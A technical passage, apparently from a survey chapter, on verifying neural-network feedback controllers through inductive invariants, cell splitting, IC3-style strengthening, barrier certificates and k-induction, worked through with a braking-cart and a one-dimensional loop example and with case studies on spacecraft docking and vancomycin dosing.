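
Bounds are convergent if their error shrinks to zero uniformly over S as the cells shrink. If the bounds are convergent, S is bounded and its margin m is positive, then once the cells are narrow enough, the error on every cell is less than m and every cell passes. Finitely many cells of that width cover S, so splitting eventually produces a proof, although it may take 1.6 billion cells.

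With a margin of zero there is no such guarantee. Some state in S then has its successor exactly on the boundary, and any cell containing that state passes only if the error in the outward direction is exactly zero. The interval [−2.5, 2.5] in the original loop A has zero margin because 2.5 maps to itself, but it passes at that end because the control is constant nearby and interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of exactly 2.5. In the modified loop, [−2.1, 2.1] also has zero margin, and interval arithmetic fails at every cell size.

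If S is not inductive, the search can end only with a refutation, and Zhou and Tripakis's third step finds one in most cases. Suppose that S is a box, the loop is continuous and the bounds are convergent. If a state x in S has a successor outside S, then so do all states close enough to x, and a small enough cell around x contains only states that leave S. The program eventually finds such a cell if it processes cells in the order it created them. Zhou and Tripakis warn that their algorithm may split cells forever, but under these assumptions this can happen only when S is inductive with a margin of zero.

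Showing that every state in a cell leaves the set can take longer than finding one state that does. For S = [−2.05, 2.05] in the modified loop, the states near 2.0 that leave the set run from about 1.958 to 2.003. Repeated halving does not produce a cell inside this range until the eighth round. If the program also computed the successor of each cell's midpoint, it would find in the fifth round that 1.986 moves to 2.083, which is outside the set. This test takes little computation and gives the engineer a concrete state to simulate.

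Some errors do not shrink as the cells get smaller. If the model includes a disturbance of unknown size up to δ, the next state is uncertain by that amount however small the cell is. Rounding error also remains. Once these fixed errors dominate, further splitting has no effect, and the engineer needs a set with a larger margin.

### Adaptive splitting

A uniform grid has to be fine enough for its most difficult cell, but each cell only needs an error below its own margin, the distance from its true image to the boundary of S. Margins vary a great deal between cells. Zhou and Tripakis already use this variation by never splitting a finished cell. Later programs also choose where, when and along which axis to split.

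The contraction-guided program of Harapanahalli and colleagues, which splits cells whose images grow fastest, rests on a bound for how far the computed box can stray from any one true run that starts in it. Without disturbances, the distance after time t is at most

e^(ct)·(initial distance) + b·((e^(ct) − 1)/c)·(error of the network bounds).

Here c is the rate at which the computed box expands, or contracts if c is negative, and b measures how strongly the control acts on the plant. Splitting a cell reduces the first term, and reanalyzing the network on the smaller cell reduces the second. The network analysis usually takes more computation, so the program can stop updating the network bounds at a certain depth but continue splitting cells. Cells beyond that depth reuse the bounds of the larger cell that contains them.

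On a double integrator, with three levels of splitting and new network bounds computed only at the coarsest level, the program took 0.079 seconds and enclosed the final states in an area of 0.10. Reach-LP with four uniform cells took 0.212 seconds and gave an area of 0.15. Adaptive splitting does not always give a tighter result. For a vehicle with four state variables, one setting took 2.64 seconds, compared with 4.27 for a uniform partition, but the volume of the final box rose from 0.80 to 0.99. These results cover only five steps for the double integrator and 1.25 seconds for the vehicle, and do not apply to later times.

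This program divides a cell along every axis at once, which produces 2ⁿ pieces for n state variables, or 4,096 for twelve. Shi and colleagues instead halve a cell along a single axis. They try each axis and choose the one whose two halves together violate the condition least, according to the computed bounds.

Their results hold for unlimited time, because the condition they verify covers one step from every state in a region. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a kind of energy that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. For every state x in a box with V(x) < ρ, the next state x′ must lie in the box and satisfy

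V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

with a fixed κ > 0. Then V(x′) is below ρ as well, so the states in the box with V(x) < ρ form an inductive set. The condition demands more than induction does, since the state must also approach the equilibrium.

Shi and colleagues split the box while they train the controller and V, and the training reduces the computed violation on each cell. They argue that the more common approach, which trains on concrete counterexamples, removes most true violations but leaves the verifier's bounds loose, so spurious exits remain. Their controller for a simulated quadrotor that observes only part of its state took 0.8 hours to verify, compared with 8.9 hours for an earlier controller, and was proven to stabilise a region 164 times as large. With full knowledge of the state, the verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds. These comparisons involve different networks, so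 they do not measure the effect of better splitting alone. The approach also does not help an authority that has to assess a finished controller.

Splitting creates many similar problems, and a verifier can reuse results from one in the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies this to Lyapunov conditions for spacecraft controllers. A conflict is a combination of assumptions that the solver has already found impossible. A conflict found in a cell also holds in every part of that cell, so the solver can rule out the combination there without repeating the work. In the spacecraft experiment, 189 queries needed no splitting. For the rest, a 1,200-second limit prevented the program from splitting indefinitely.

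### Branch-and-bound on closed loops

A verifier can divide the network's behaviour instead of the states. It picks a ReLU that may be active or inactive in the current cell and treats the two cases as separate problems. Branch-and-bound is the general name for searches that bound each subproblem, discard those that pass, and divide the rest.

In the modified loop A, splitting ReLU units into their two cases solves the zero-margin problem for [−2.1, 2.1], where the state 2.0 moves exactly to 2.1. Splitting ReLU(x − 2.0) immediately places a cut at 2.0. Repeatedly halving the interval never does, because every cut then lies at 2.1 times a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and 2.0/2.1 = 20/21 is not such a fraction. Once the program has also split the other units that switch nearby, linear bounds are exact on every piece, and the proof succeeds if the program computes with exact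 fractions.

More generally, if the plant is linear and the state of every ReLU is fixed, the closed loop is linear on the remaining region, and a linear program finds its exact maximum. The number of combinations of ReLU states is finite, so a complete search decides whether a polytope is inductive, whatever the margin. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a nonlinear plant adds an error that splitting the ReLUs does not remove.

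*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines both kinds of splitting. Its program, CLIPPER, represents the loop over several time steps as one chain of calculations. It can split the state at any step or the input of any unit in the network, and it chooses between splits by using a gradient to estimate how much each would tighten the final bound. When it splits the state, it also recomputes its enclosure of the nonlinear plant on the smaller region.

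The evaluation of CLIPPER used twelve problems from a 2025 verification competition, with the continuous-time plants replaced by discrete-time approximations. Eight of the twelve specifications hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. For the four that do not hold, it computed the reachable sets. CORA, the strongest of the five other tools, completed eight problems. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on an adaptive cruise control with six state variables, and the next fastest tool took 10 seconds. On one navigation problem, however, CLIPPER took 865 seconds and CORA took 265. None of the tools could handle a quadrotor with twelve state variables or a docking spacecraft with four.

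In a separate test on two of the problems, splitting states at later steps reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, compared with making the same number of splits only at the start. It took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

All the CLIPPER results cover horizons of 10 to 50 steps, so none proves safety for unlimited time. The method could perform an inductive check if the horizon were set to one step, with all of S as the starting set and every state outside S treated as unsafe. Splits at later steps would then have no role, though they could help with k-induction, which checks several steps ahead. If the one-step check ended without a proof, the engineer would have to return to the start of the sorting procedure, because an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe, as Akinwande and colleagues note.

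## Strengthening the invariant

When a state in the candidate set S actually steps outside it, better analysis will not help, and the engineer has to change the set or the controller. The usual change is to shrink the set. This makes the one-step condition easier to satisfy because there are fewer starting states to check, but it also makes the condition harder because their successors must land in a smaller target. Either effect can outweigh the other, as four nested sets for loop B show. All four also require p ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, and d(v) is the stopping distance.

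| Set | Area | Inductive | A step out of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 1 | 1 | no | (1, 0.5) to (1.05, 0.4) |
| p + d(v) ≤ 1 | 0.81 | yes | none |
| p + 0.55v ≤ 1 | 0.73 | no | (0.45, 1) to (0.55, 0.9) |
| p + v ≤ 1 | 0.5 | yes | none |

The third set lies inside the second, so a cart that starts anywhere in it stops before the wall, but the set still isn't inductive. At (0.45, 1), the sum p + 0.55v is exactly 1, and one step later it is 0.55 + 0.495 = 1.045, so the cart leaves the set before it stops. Shrinking a set little by little therefore doesn't necessarily bring it steadily closer to passing the check. Lowering only the limit on p never works in loop B, because a moving cart at the new limit still crosses it.

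### One inequality for the braking cart

The set p + v ≤ 1, with p ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, meets all three conditions of the induction rule. Runs start at p = 0 with v ≤ 1, so the sum is initially at most 1. Since v is never negative, p + v ≤ 1 implies p ≤ 1, which is the safety property. The one-step condition follows from the bound u ≤ −v in the earlier analysis of this triangle, which gives p′ + v′ = p + 1.1v + 0.1u ≤ p + v. The position never decreases and the speed stays between 0 and 1, so the successor also satisfies the other limits.

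At v = 0.5 the cart needs a distance of 0.15 to stop, but the inequality requires it to be at least 0.5 from the wall. The inequality therefore excludes positions between 0.5 and 0.85 at that speed, although a cart there would stop in time. The proof still holds because runs from Init never visit those states. The exclusion would matter if carts could start at p = 0.2 with full speed, because they would stop at 0.75, but their initial sum of 1.2 would put them outside the set.

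The inequality p + v ≤ 1 is the only one of the form p + kv ≤ c, with k > 0, that works. The initial state (0, 1) requires k ≤ c. The set also includes a cart stopped at p = c, which is safe only if c ≤ 1. The state (c − k, 1) lies on the edge of the set, and p + kv equals c + 0.1(1 − k) at its successor, so k must be at least 1. Only k = c = 1 satisfies all three requirements, each with equality.

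That lack of slack defeats interval arithmetic. Suppose a verifier uses the fact that p + v ≤ 1 but bounds the other terms of

p′ + v′ = (p + v) + 0.1v + 0.1u

separately. On the cell 0 ≤ v ≤ w, the first term is at most 1, the second at most 0.1w, and the third at most 0, because the controller's output at v = 0 is 0. The computed limit is 1 + 0.1w. It exceeds 1 by 0.01 for a cell of width 0.1 and by 0.0001 for a cell of width 0.001, so the check fails at every resolution. Only the lowest cell causes trouble. The cells from 0.001 to 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1 all pass in exact arithmetic, because the weakest value of 0.1u in each of them exactly cancels the largest value of 0.1v.

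If w ≤ 0.1, the controller's single ReLU is active throughout the lowest cell, so u = −10v exactly. Using this relation instead of the separate limits makes the sum p + v + 0.1v − v = p + 0.1v, which is at most p + v, so the cell passes.

No other strengthening can provide the missing slack, because no non-empty compact set has a positive margin in loop B. If such a set is inductive, every run in it eventually stops, so it contains a stopped state. Every stopped state is an equilibrium, so the one with the largest position maps to itself. That state also lies on the edge of the set, so the margin there is zero.

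### Excluding counterexamples and generalising

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli describe two ways to repair a failed induction in their textbook *Temporal Verification of Reactive Systems*, which Bradley takes as his starting point. One is to invent a stronger assertion all at once. The other, which they strongly recommend whenever possible, is to prove small facts first and use them in later proofs.

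The second way works for Loop B. The bound 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 is inductive on its own, and p + v ≤ 1 is inductive given that bound. Without the bound, p + v ≤ 1 is not inductive. For example, a cart at p = −1 with v = 2 has p + v = 1, but one step later the sum is −0.8 + 1.9 = 1.1.

Sometimes none of the facts needed for a proof is inductive on its own. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y both start at 1 and each step replaces both by x + y. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, but their conjunction is. A prover can still work in small steps if it assumes the property y ≥ 1 while proving x ≥ 0, then uses x ≥ 0 to prove y ≥ 1. The two proofs together establish that the conjunction is inductive, so the argument is not circular. When three variables feed into one another in a ring, assuming the property is not enough, and the prover has to find several facts at the same time.

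Counterexamples to induction can guide the search for a stronger invariant. In an early version for linear inequalities, a solver finds a state s that satisfies the property but has a successor that violates it. The program then looks for an inequality a₀x₀ + … + aₙ ≥ 0 that is inductive and false at s. If it finds one, it adds it to the proof and checks the property again. Otherwise, it examines other counterexamples and may return to s later, since the inequalities found in the meantime may make s easier to exclude. When a later version for hardware designs can't exclude s, it treats s as a bad state and then examines the states that lead to it. Because such a design has finitely many states, this version always ends with a proof or a real violation.

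Finding an inequality is the important step because it removes many states besides s. In loop B, removing only the point (1, 0.5) leaves (1, 0.49), (1, 0.48) and infinitely many others. The inequality p + v ≤ 1 removes them all. Removing only bad predecessors can also go on forever in a system with real-valued states, as it did in loop A, where the limit kept falling from 3 towards 2.5.

Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, introduced IC3, an algorithm for hardware designs that handles facts which depend on one another. It keeps a list of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ is Init, each Fᵢ contains at least the states reachable in i steps or fewer, and every successor of a state in Fᵢ lies in Fᵢ₊₁. All of these sets lie within the safety property. The algorithm then works as follows:

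1. It asks whether some state s in Fₖ has an unsafe successor.
2. If so, it looks for a simple condition that excludes s and that one step from Fₖ preserves. If a predecessor t of s prevents this, it deals with t first.
3. If no such s remains, it adds a new set to the list and carries forward every condition that still holds one step later. Groups of conditions can move forward together, even if none of them could do so alone.
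4. If two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is inductive and the proof is complete.

The algorithm can use a condition that holds only for the first few steps, so it doesn't immediately need a permanent reason for excluding s. Each solver query covers a single step. These queries are small for a circuit, but for a neural-network loop each would be a network verification problem, and the algorithm may make a great many of them.

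### Cutting away good states

Strengthening the invariant this way relies on the counterexamples being real. If they come from the verifier's error, the procedure removes states that were never a problem, and each removal shrinks the set in which the remaining states' successors must land.

Take loop A with the property |x| ≤ 2 and Init = [−1.5, 1.5]. The set [−2, 2] is inductive, since 2 moves to 1.9. Suppose the verifier's limits are too wide by 0.25 on each side. For x = 2 it computes a limit of 2.15 and reports an exit. The limit stays within 2 only for x up to 1.875, so the procedure cuts the set down to [−1.875, 1.875]. Now the states above 1.771 appear to leave. The upper ends of the successive sets are

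2, 1.875, 1.771, 1.684, 1.612, 1.551, 1.501, 1.459.

After seven rounds the procedure has removed the initial state 1.5 from the candidate, so the proof fails. A program that treats its counterexamples as real would report that a run from 1.5 can become unsafe, even though the first candidate was inductive.

With Init = [−1, 1], the same cuts would approach 1.25 without ever reaching it, and none of the resulting sets would pass. A larger cut, straight to [−1.2, 1.2], gives a set that passes immediately.

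In loop B, a single spurious counterexample can make the procedure exclude an initial state. Interval arithmetic wrongly reports that a nearly stopped cart at the wall leaves the set p + v ≤ 1. If the procedure then lowers the limit to 0.99, the set no longer contains the initial state (0, 1). Generalising from the spurious counterexample makes the damage worse, because it removes a whole strip of states.

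The remedy is the sorting procedure described earlier, which computes f(s) before removing s and leaves the set unchanged if the exit is spurious. Versions of IC3 for infinite-state systems do something similar. They work on a simplified model, replay each counterexample on the real system, and refine the model if the replay fails.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes the smaller set by a function. In discrete time, a function B is a certificate if

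- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The set where B ≤ 0 then meets the three conditions of the induction rule, so a barrier certificate is a strengthening in another notation. For loop B, with speeds between 0 and 1, B = p + v − 1 is one. (A k-inductive certificate relaxes the third condition by looking several steps ahead.)

Zhu and colleagues use a stricter third condition, which requires that B not increase on any step from any state. This removes the "if" from the condition but rejects some functions that would work. In loop A with the property |x| ≤ 3, the function |x| − 2 describes the inductive set [−2, 2], but it fails the stricter test because it rises from 1 to 1.1 when the state moves from 3 to 3.1.

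In continuous time, the third condition applies on the surface B = 0, where *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) requires that B does not increase. Taken literally, this isn't quite enough. If ẋ = 1 and B(x) = x³, then B changes at a rate of 3x², which is 0 at x = 0. The condition therefore holds, yet a run from −1 passes through 0 into the region where B is positive. The stricter rule mentioned earlier, that B must decrease on the surface, rules out this case.

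The certificate can itself be a neural network. Peruffo and colleagues train one on sampled states, and a solver then searches the whole state space for violations of the three conditions. If it finds any, they are added to the training data and training resumes, a cycle that may never end. If it finds none, the certificate is valid, however unreliable the training was.

A random sample almost never lands exactly on the edge of the set, where B equals 0, so they trained on a belt of states where B is close to 0. Training could then lower the penalty by producing a function that left no samples in the belt, so they added a reward for samples in the belt where B decreases. The original penalty also stopped as soon as the samples had the right sign, so the resulting functions barely met the conditions between samples, or failed them, and the solver refuted them easily. Rewarding values well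 clear of zero gave the certificates some margin.

One of the two solvers, dReal, is reliable when it reports that no violation exists, but the violations it does report may hold only up to a numerical tolerance. Adding a state with a spurious violation to the training data pushes B in the wrong direction, which is the learned equivalent of cutting away good states.

True counterexamples can also hinder training. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, describe a "whack-a-mole" problem, in which correcting the network at some points creates violations at others, so training keeps making corrections without progressing.

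### Certificates for spacecraft docking

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied the train-check-retrain cycle to a spacecraft that has to dock with another. Its state is two position coordinates and two velocities. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, and the controller sets two thrusts of up to 1 newton each. The speed limit at distance r from the target is 0.2 + 0.002054r metres per second. The goal region is a square with 0.7-metre sides around the target.

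Their certificate V proves two things at once, that the spacecraft avoids the unsafe states and that it eventually reaches the goal. For some α > β and ε > 0,

- V ≤ β at every initial state,
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state,
- outside the goal, V ≤ β implies that V falls by at least ε in the next step.

The spacecraft stays in the set V ≤ β until it arrives. Since V can't fall forever, the spacecraft must arrive. The conditions don't guarantee anything about what happens after that.

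Exempting the goal also avoids loop B's problem with stopped carts. Let the goal be v ≤ 0.05 with p ≤ 0.8, and let V = p + d(v) + 0.1v. During a run, p + d(v) stays constant, and 0.1v falls by at least 0.005 at every step that starts with v > 0.05. V is at most 0.65 at the start and above 1 past the wall. With β = 0.7, α = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the conditions on V hold with a margin, so a verifier with a small fixed error could confirm them. The guarantee does not cover a cart that creeps forward after reaching the goal.

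In the docking experiments, the controller had two hidden layers of 20 units and the certificate network had two of 30. Mandal and colleagues kept both small so that Marabou, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, could handle them. In each round, they trained the two networks together until the training penalty was zero, then used Marabou to search for a violation. They added each counterexample and points near it to the training data, so that the networks would correct more than one state. Training required V to fall by 10⁻⁴ per step, while the final proof required only 10⁻⁷.

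The experiments covered five starting regions, from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5] in both coordinates, with five trials for each and a 12-hour limit. The plain certificate succeeded in only one of the 25 trials, for the smallest region, but two changes improved this result.

The first, called filtering, fixes V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so the network only has to learn its values elsewhere. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. The decrease condition also becomes easier to learn, because a step into the goal always lowers V.

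The second change divides the task into stages. The first controller covers a small region around the target. The next starts further out and only has to reach the safe set of the first certificate, where the first controller takes over.

| Starting region | Certificate | Verified trials | Mean time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | filtered, one stage | 5 of 5 | 1.9 |
| [−3, 3] | filtered, one stage | 2 of 5 | 1.8 |
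| [−3, 3] | filtered, two stages | 5 of 5 | 2.6 |
| [−5, 5] | filtered, one stage | 0 of 5 | over 12 |
| [−5, 5] | filtered, two stages | 5 of 5 | 3.0 |
| [−11, 11] | filtered, five stages | 5 of 5 | 7.7 |

The fastest trial for [−11, 11] took 5.7 hours. These times make the method look a little better than it is, because for the earlier stages they count only the fastest of the five trials, and the two-stage proof for [−5, 5] builds on a first stage that succeeded in two trials out of five. The failed trials ran out of time, which is not evidence that their controllers were unsafe. The controllers in these results also changed along with their certificates. If a controller were already finished, only the certificate could change, and the method might not find one.

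### A drug-dosing network with a separate proof of the loop

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently in *Vancomycert*. Their network doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours, it chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit C.

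After a single dose the concentration rises, peaks and then falls. In their model the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Writing K for the peak after a dose of 1 and D(c) for the network's dose at concentration c, the condition on the network is

c + K·D(c) ≤ C for every c between 0 and C.

This uses the network only once and is linear in its output, so Marabou can check it. It doesn't include time or the shape of the concentration curve.

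The rest is a proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, by induction on the number of doses. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, all earlier doses are past their peaks when the next one is due. Their contributions only fall from then on, and the new dose adds at most K·D(c). The total therefore stays below C until the following dose, when the same argument applies. A single specification, written in a language called Vehicle, produces both the queries for Marabou and the assumptions of the Rocq proof, so the two can't become inconsistent.

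This division of the proof resembles Zhou and Tripakis's bridge predicates, except that a person finds the intermediate condition and proves the second half for all time and for any values of the drug model's constants. The half checked with Marabou holds only for the constants used in that check, so the network must be checked again for a patient with different values.

The condition has zero margin at c = C, where the only permissible dose is 0. The network's output is always slightly positive, and Marabou can't handle the strict inequality that arises when it negates the condition. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the range of c. The network must satisfy the condition strictly up to 0.99C. Between 0.99C and C, its dose must be below a small threshold, and the proof counts any dose below that threshold as zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the equipment giving no dose when the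 network's output is below the threshold.

The theorem's total concentration sums only over the network's doses, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument would cover that drug if its concentration only falls, but the proof would need an extra term for it. The Rocq proof also takes Marabou's answer as an unchecked assumption, so an error in Marabou would invalidate the result. A network can easily be safe by giving too little of the drug, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well this one treats patients.

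### Choosing the set before the controller

So far the controller has been fixed, and the set has been chosen to fit it. An engineer who can still train the controller can instead choose a simple set first and train the controller to keep the system inside it, as in the polytope training described earlier. The engineer then doesn't have to search for an invariant, and the verifier works with a shape that suits its bounds.

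Chung and Kousik do this with a training signal computed from the whole set, which is meant to avoid the whack-a-mole problem. Their program computes the exact image of the set, then finds the smallest factor r such that scaling the starting set by r, while keeping the target fixed, puts some successor outside the target. If r is greater than 1, no state in the original set leaves. Otherwise, training tries to increase r. In loop A with the set [−3, 3], the first states to leave are at ±2.917, so r is 0.972. Raising the controller's maximum force from 0.5 to just over 0.6 would raise r above 1. Computing r requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, and their experiments went up to 240 units.

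If the actuator can't deliver more than 0.5, no training will make [−3, 3] inductive, so the set must be chosen to suit the plant. Harapanahalli and Coogan give the example of a mass with position x₁ and speed x₂, whose acceleration equals the applied force. No box around the origin is invariant under any controller, for the same reason that p ≤ 1 fails in loop B. But with the force −2x₁ − 3x₂, the sums 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both shrink towards zero, so limits on these two sums define an invariant set. The controlled invariant sets in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* are also candidates.

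The set can change during training. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from a known controller with a quadratic certificate, then trains both the controller and the certificate to enlarge the certified region. The starting point matters because training both from random values often fails to converge, according to *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026). Its method first teaches the network to imitate a standard linear controller, then trains a certificate for that controller, and finally trains the two together with a verifier.

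Every version still needs a final check that the control limits and the one-step condition hold at every state in the set. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) points out that clipping the control on training samples doesn't prove that it stays within its limits everywhere. If the check fails, the controller goes back to training.

A set that excludes too many safe states also slows down a controller trained to stay inside it. Suppose the cart in loop B should get close to the wall quickly, and the engineer trains it to stay within p + v ≤ 1. Its speed can then never exceed its distance from the wall, so each step covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance. Starting from (0, 1), the cart needs at least 44 steps to come within 0.01 of the wall. With the exact limit p + d(v) ≤ 1, it could coast for four steps at full speed and one at half speed, brake fully on the other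 ten, and stop at the wall after 15 steps. The simple inequality did no harm when the controller was already fixed, because the runs stayed far from its edge, but training the controller to satisfy it makes the cart take almost three times as long.

Zhu and colleagues avoid retraining by enforcing the set while the system runs. If the network's action would take the state out of the inductive set found for their simpler program, the program's action replaces it. This works however irregular the network is, and the monitoring typically added a few per cent to the running time. But the proof covers only the network and the program together, and a cart with the set p + v ≤ 1 would still need its 44 steps.

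## k-induction: the rule, and when no k is enough

Strengthening requires someone to find a smaller set. k-induction keeps the safety property P as it is and changes the proof rule. Instead of showing that one safe state always leads to another, the verifier shows that k consecutive safe states do. The rule has two conditions:

- Base case: the first k states of every run from Init lie in P.
- Step: whenever k consecutive states of the loop lie in P, the next state also lies in P.

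The base case shows that the first k states of any run lie in P, and the induction step extends this to each later state in turn, so every reachable state lies in P. For k = 1, this is ordinary induction with P as the candidate set.

A path that breaks the inductive step may start anywhere in P, including at states that no run visits, but it must stay safe for k states before it exits. Often no such path exists. The modulo-4 counter with the property s ≠ 7 is an example. Ordinary induction fails, and so does k = 3, because the safe states 4, 5 and 6 lead to 7. For k = 4, the path would need a predecessor of 4, and there is none because 3 goes back to 0. The property is therefore 4-inductive.

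The step holds for k exactly when every run that leaves P does so after fewer than k consecutive safe states. If it holds for some k, it holds for every larger k.

*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) described the method for digital circuits. According to Sheeran's lecture slides *SAT-based verification*, Stålmarck invented it during a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs of circuits. In the 2000 paper's numbering, induction with depth i assumes i + 1 safe states, so depth 0 is ordinary induction. Most of the paper's circuits needed only a small depth, but delays increased the depth required. A plain 11-bit counter took 0.16 seconds at depth 0. Counters of the same width with one, two or three delay stages at the output needed depths of 2, 6 and 10, and took 46, 283 and 526 seconds.

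A failed base case is a real violation, because the path starts in Init. A failed step is harder to interpret because its path may start from an unreachable state, as *PKind* (2011) points out. The usual response is to increase k. The PKind program also looks for other invariants while it runs and adds them to the step's assumptions, which can rule out the unreachable starting state directly.

### Strengthening in disguise

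Every successful k-induction proof yields an ordinary inductive set. Let Pₖ be the set of states x for which x and its next k − 1 successors all lie in P. Suppose the step holds for k, and take any x in Pₖ. The states x, f(x), …, fᵏ⁻¹(x) lie in P by definition, so fᵏ(x) also lies in P by the step. Then f(x) and its next k − 1 successors all lie in P, so f(x) is in Pₖ. Pₖ is therefore inductive. It also contains Init by the base case and is a subset of P, so it meets all three conditions of the induction rule.

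The converse also holds. If Pₖ is inductive and x is in Pₖ, then f(x) is in Pₖ, so fᵏ(x) is in P, as the step requires.

If the step holds, Pₖ is also M, the largest inductive subset of P. Pₖ always contains M, because a state whose whole future is safe has k safe states ahead of it, and no inductive subset of P can be larger than M. The step therefore holds exactly when Pₖ = M. Building M by repeatedly removing states with unsafe successors produces the sets P₁, P₂, P₃, …, and k-induction succeeds if this process finishes within k − 1 rounds. For the counter, P₄ contains all integers except 4, 5, 6 and 7.

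An engineer who strengthens P by hand can choose any inductive set between the reachable states and M, while k-induction has to use M itself. k-induction is convenient when M has a complicated shape, because nobody has to write M down. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) notes that the inductive invariant behind a k-inductive one is often much more complex, and treats k-induction as a trade-off between finding an invariant and checking it. k-induction is the worse choice when M takes infinitely many rounds to build and a simple interval would have been enough.

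The same proof also yields an inductive set that looks backwards in time. Start with S = P and replace S by

(Init ∪ f(S)) ∩ P,

k − 1 times in all. The set that remains contains the states at the end of k safe states in a row, plus those that a run from Init passes through in its first few steps. The sets never grow from one round to the next. If k-induction succeeds, Init and all successors of the last S already lie in P, so one more round would produce exactly Init ∪ f(S). Since that is no larger than S, f(S) ⊆ S. *Piecewise Analysis of Probabilistic Programs via k-Induction* (2024) credits the general theorem to Batz and colleagues. It applies to ordered structures other than sets, and *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (2026) gives a formal derivation of the shrinking sequence.

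A separate program can check such a proof by ordinary induction if the system is extended to store its past states. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) builds a circuit with k copies of the original state and k extra bits that show which copies already hold a value. The newest copy runs like the original circuit, and the older copies hold its earlier states. The property to check is that the stored states are all safe and that each later one follows from the one before it.

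### Eleven safe states for the braking cart

In loop B, P consists of the states with p ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. A cart that starts at p = 0.455 with v = 1 passes through the positions

0.455, 0.555, 0.645, 0.725, 0.795, 0.855, 0.905, 0.945, 0.975, 0.995, 1.005.

The first ten states are safe and the next is past the wall, so the induction step fails for k = 10 and every smaller k.

k-induction succeeds for k = 11, without anyone having to find an inequality such as p + v ≤ 1. The speed is at most 1 in the first of the eleven states and falls by 0.1 at each step until it reaches zero, so the cart has stopped by the eleventh state. Since that state is safe, so is the next. The base case holds because no run from Init passes p = 0.55.

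The two inductive sets behind this proof are very different. The forward-looking set, P₁₁, is M, the set of safe states with p + d(v) ≤ 1. The backward-looking set contains only the states on runs from Init and the states in which the cart is stopped in front of or at the wall.

Without the speed limit in P, every k fails. With a top speed of V, where V is a multiple of 0.1, the cart can have 10V safe states before it passes the wall, so k has to be 10V + 1. A program like PKind could prove the bound 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 separately and then use it in the inductive step.

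### When no k is enough

Suppose we shorten the time step of loop B from 0.1 to 0.05 and leave the controller unchanged. Below v = 0.1, the cart now loses half its speed at each step and never stops. From (0.99, 0.1), it approaches the wall without reaching it. If it starts 10⁻⁵ closer to the wall, it passes the wall on the tenth step, and if it starts 10⁻⁸ closer, on the twentieth. Smaller offsets delay the exit without limit, so no k works. The loop is still safe because runs from Init stay below p = 0.53, and the triangle p + v ≤ 1 is still inductive.

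Jovanović and Dutertre (2016), in *Property-Directed k-Induction*, use a similar example called "Zeno". Its variables start at x = 0 and y = 0.5 and change by

x′ = x + y, y′ = y/2.

x always stays below 1 because x + 2y keeps its initial value of 1 and y is always positive. But if x + 2y starts slightly above 1, x can stay below 1 for arbitrarily many steps before reaching it, so x < 1 is not k-inductive for any k. Adding the conditions y > 0 and x + 2y ≤ 1 makes it inductive.

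Both examples are cases of a general result. Suppose f is continuous and, for some state z, the states z, f(z), f²(z), … all lie in the interior of P. Suppose also that there are states of P arbitrarily close to z that eventually leave P. Then the step fails for every k.

To prove this, fix any k. By continuity, if a trajectory starts close enough to z, its first k states are close to z, f(z), …, fᵏ⁻¹(z), and therefore inside P. Choose such a starting state y whose trajectory eventually leaves P, and let n be the first step at which it is outside P. Then n ≥ k, so the states at steps n − k to n − 1 are k consecutive safe states followed by an unsafe one, and the induction step fails.

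If P is closed, the position of M alone can show that this happens. M is then also closed, because a limit of states with safe futures has a safe future. Suppose also that P is connected, and that M is non-empty, smaller than P and does not touch the boundary of P. Then some state z in M is a limit of states in P outside M, and those states eventually leave P. The future of z stays in M, and so strictly inside P. Both conditions hold, so no k works.

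This result does not apply to Loop B with its original time step, because M touches the wall. A cart with p + d(v) = 1 stops exactly at p = 1, so a cart slightly ahead of it passes the wall within ten steps.

No k is enough to prove the property |x| ≤ 3 for the original loop A. The largest inductive subset of [−3, 3] is [−2.5, 2.5]. The state 2.5 maps to itself, but a state slightly above it moves away, with its distance from 2.5 growing by a factor of 1.2 per step. For any k, a state that starts close enough to 2.5 therefore satisfies the property for k steps before eventually violating it. Other unstable systems with a limited control force behave the same way if the property allows states that the controller is too weak to hold.

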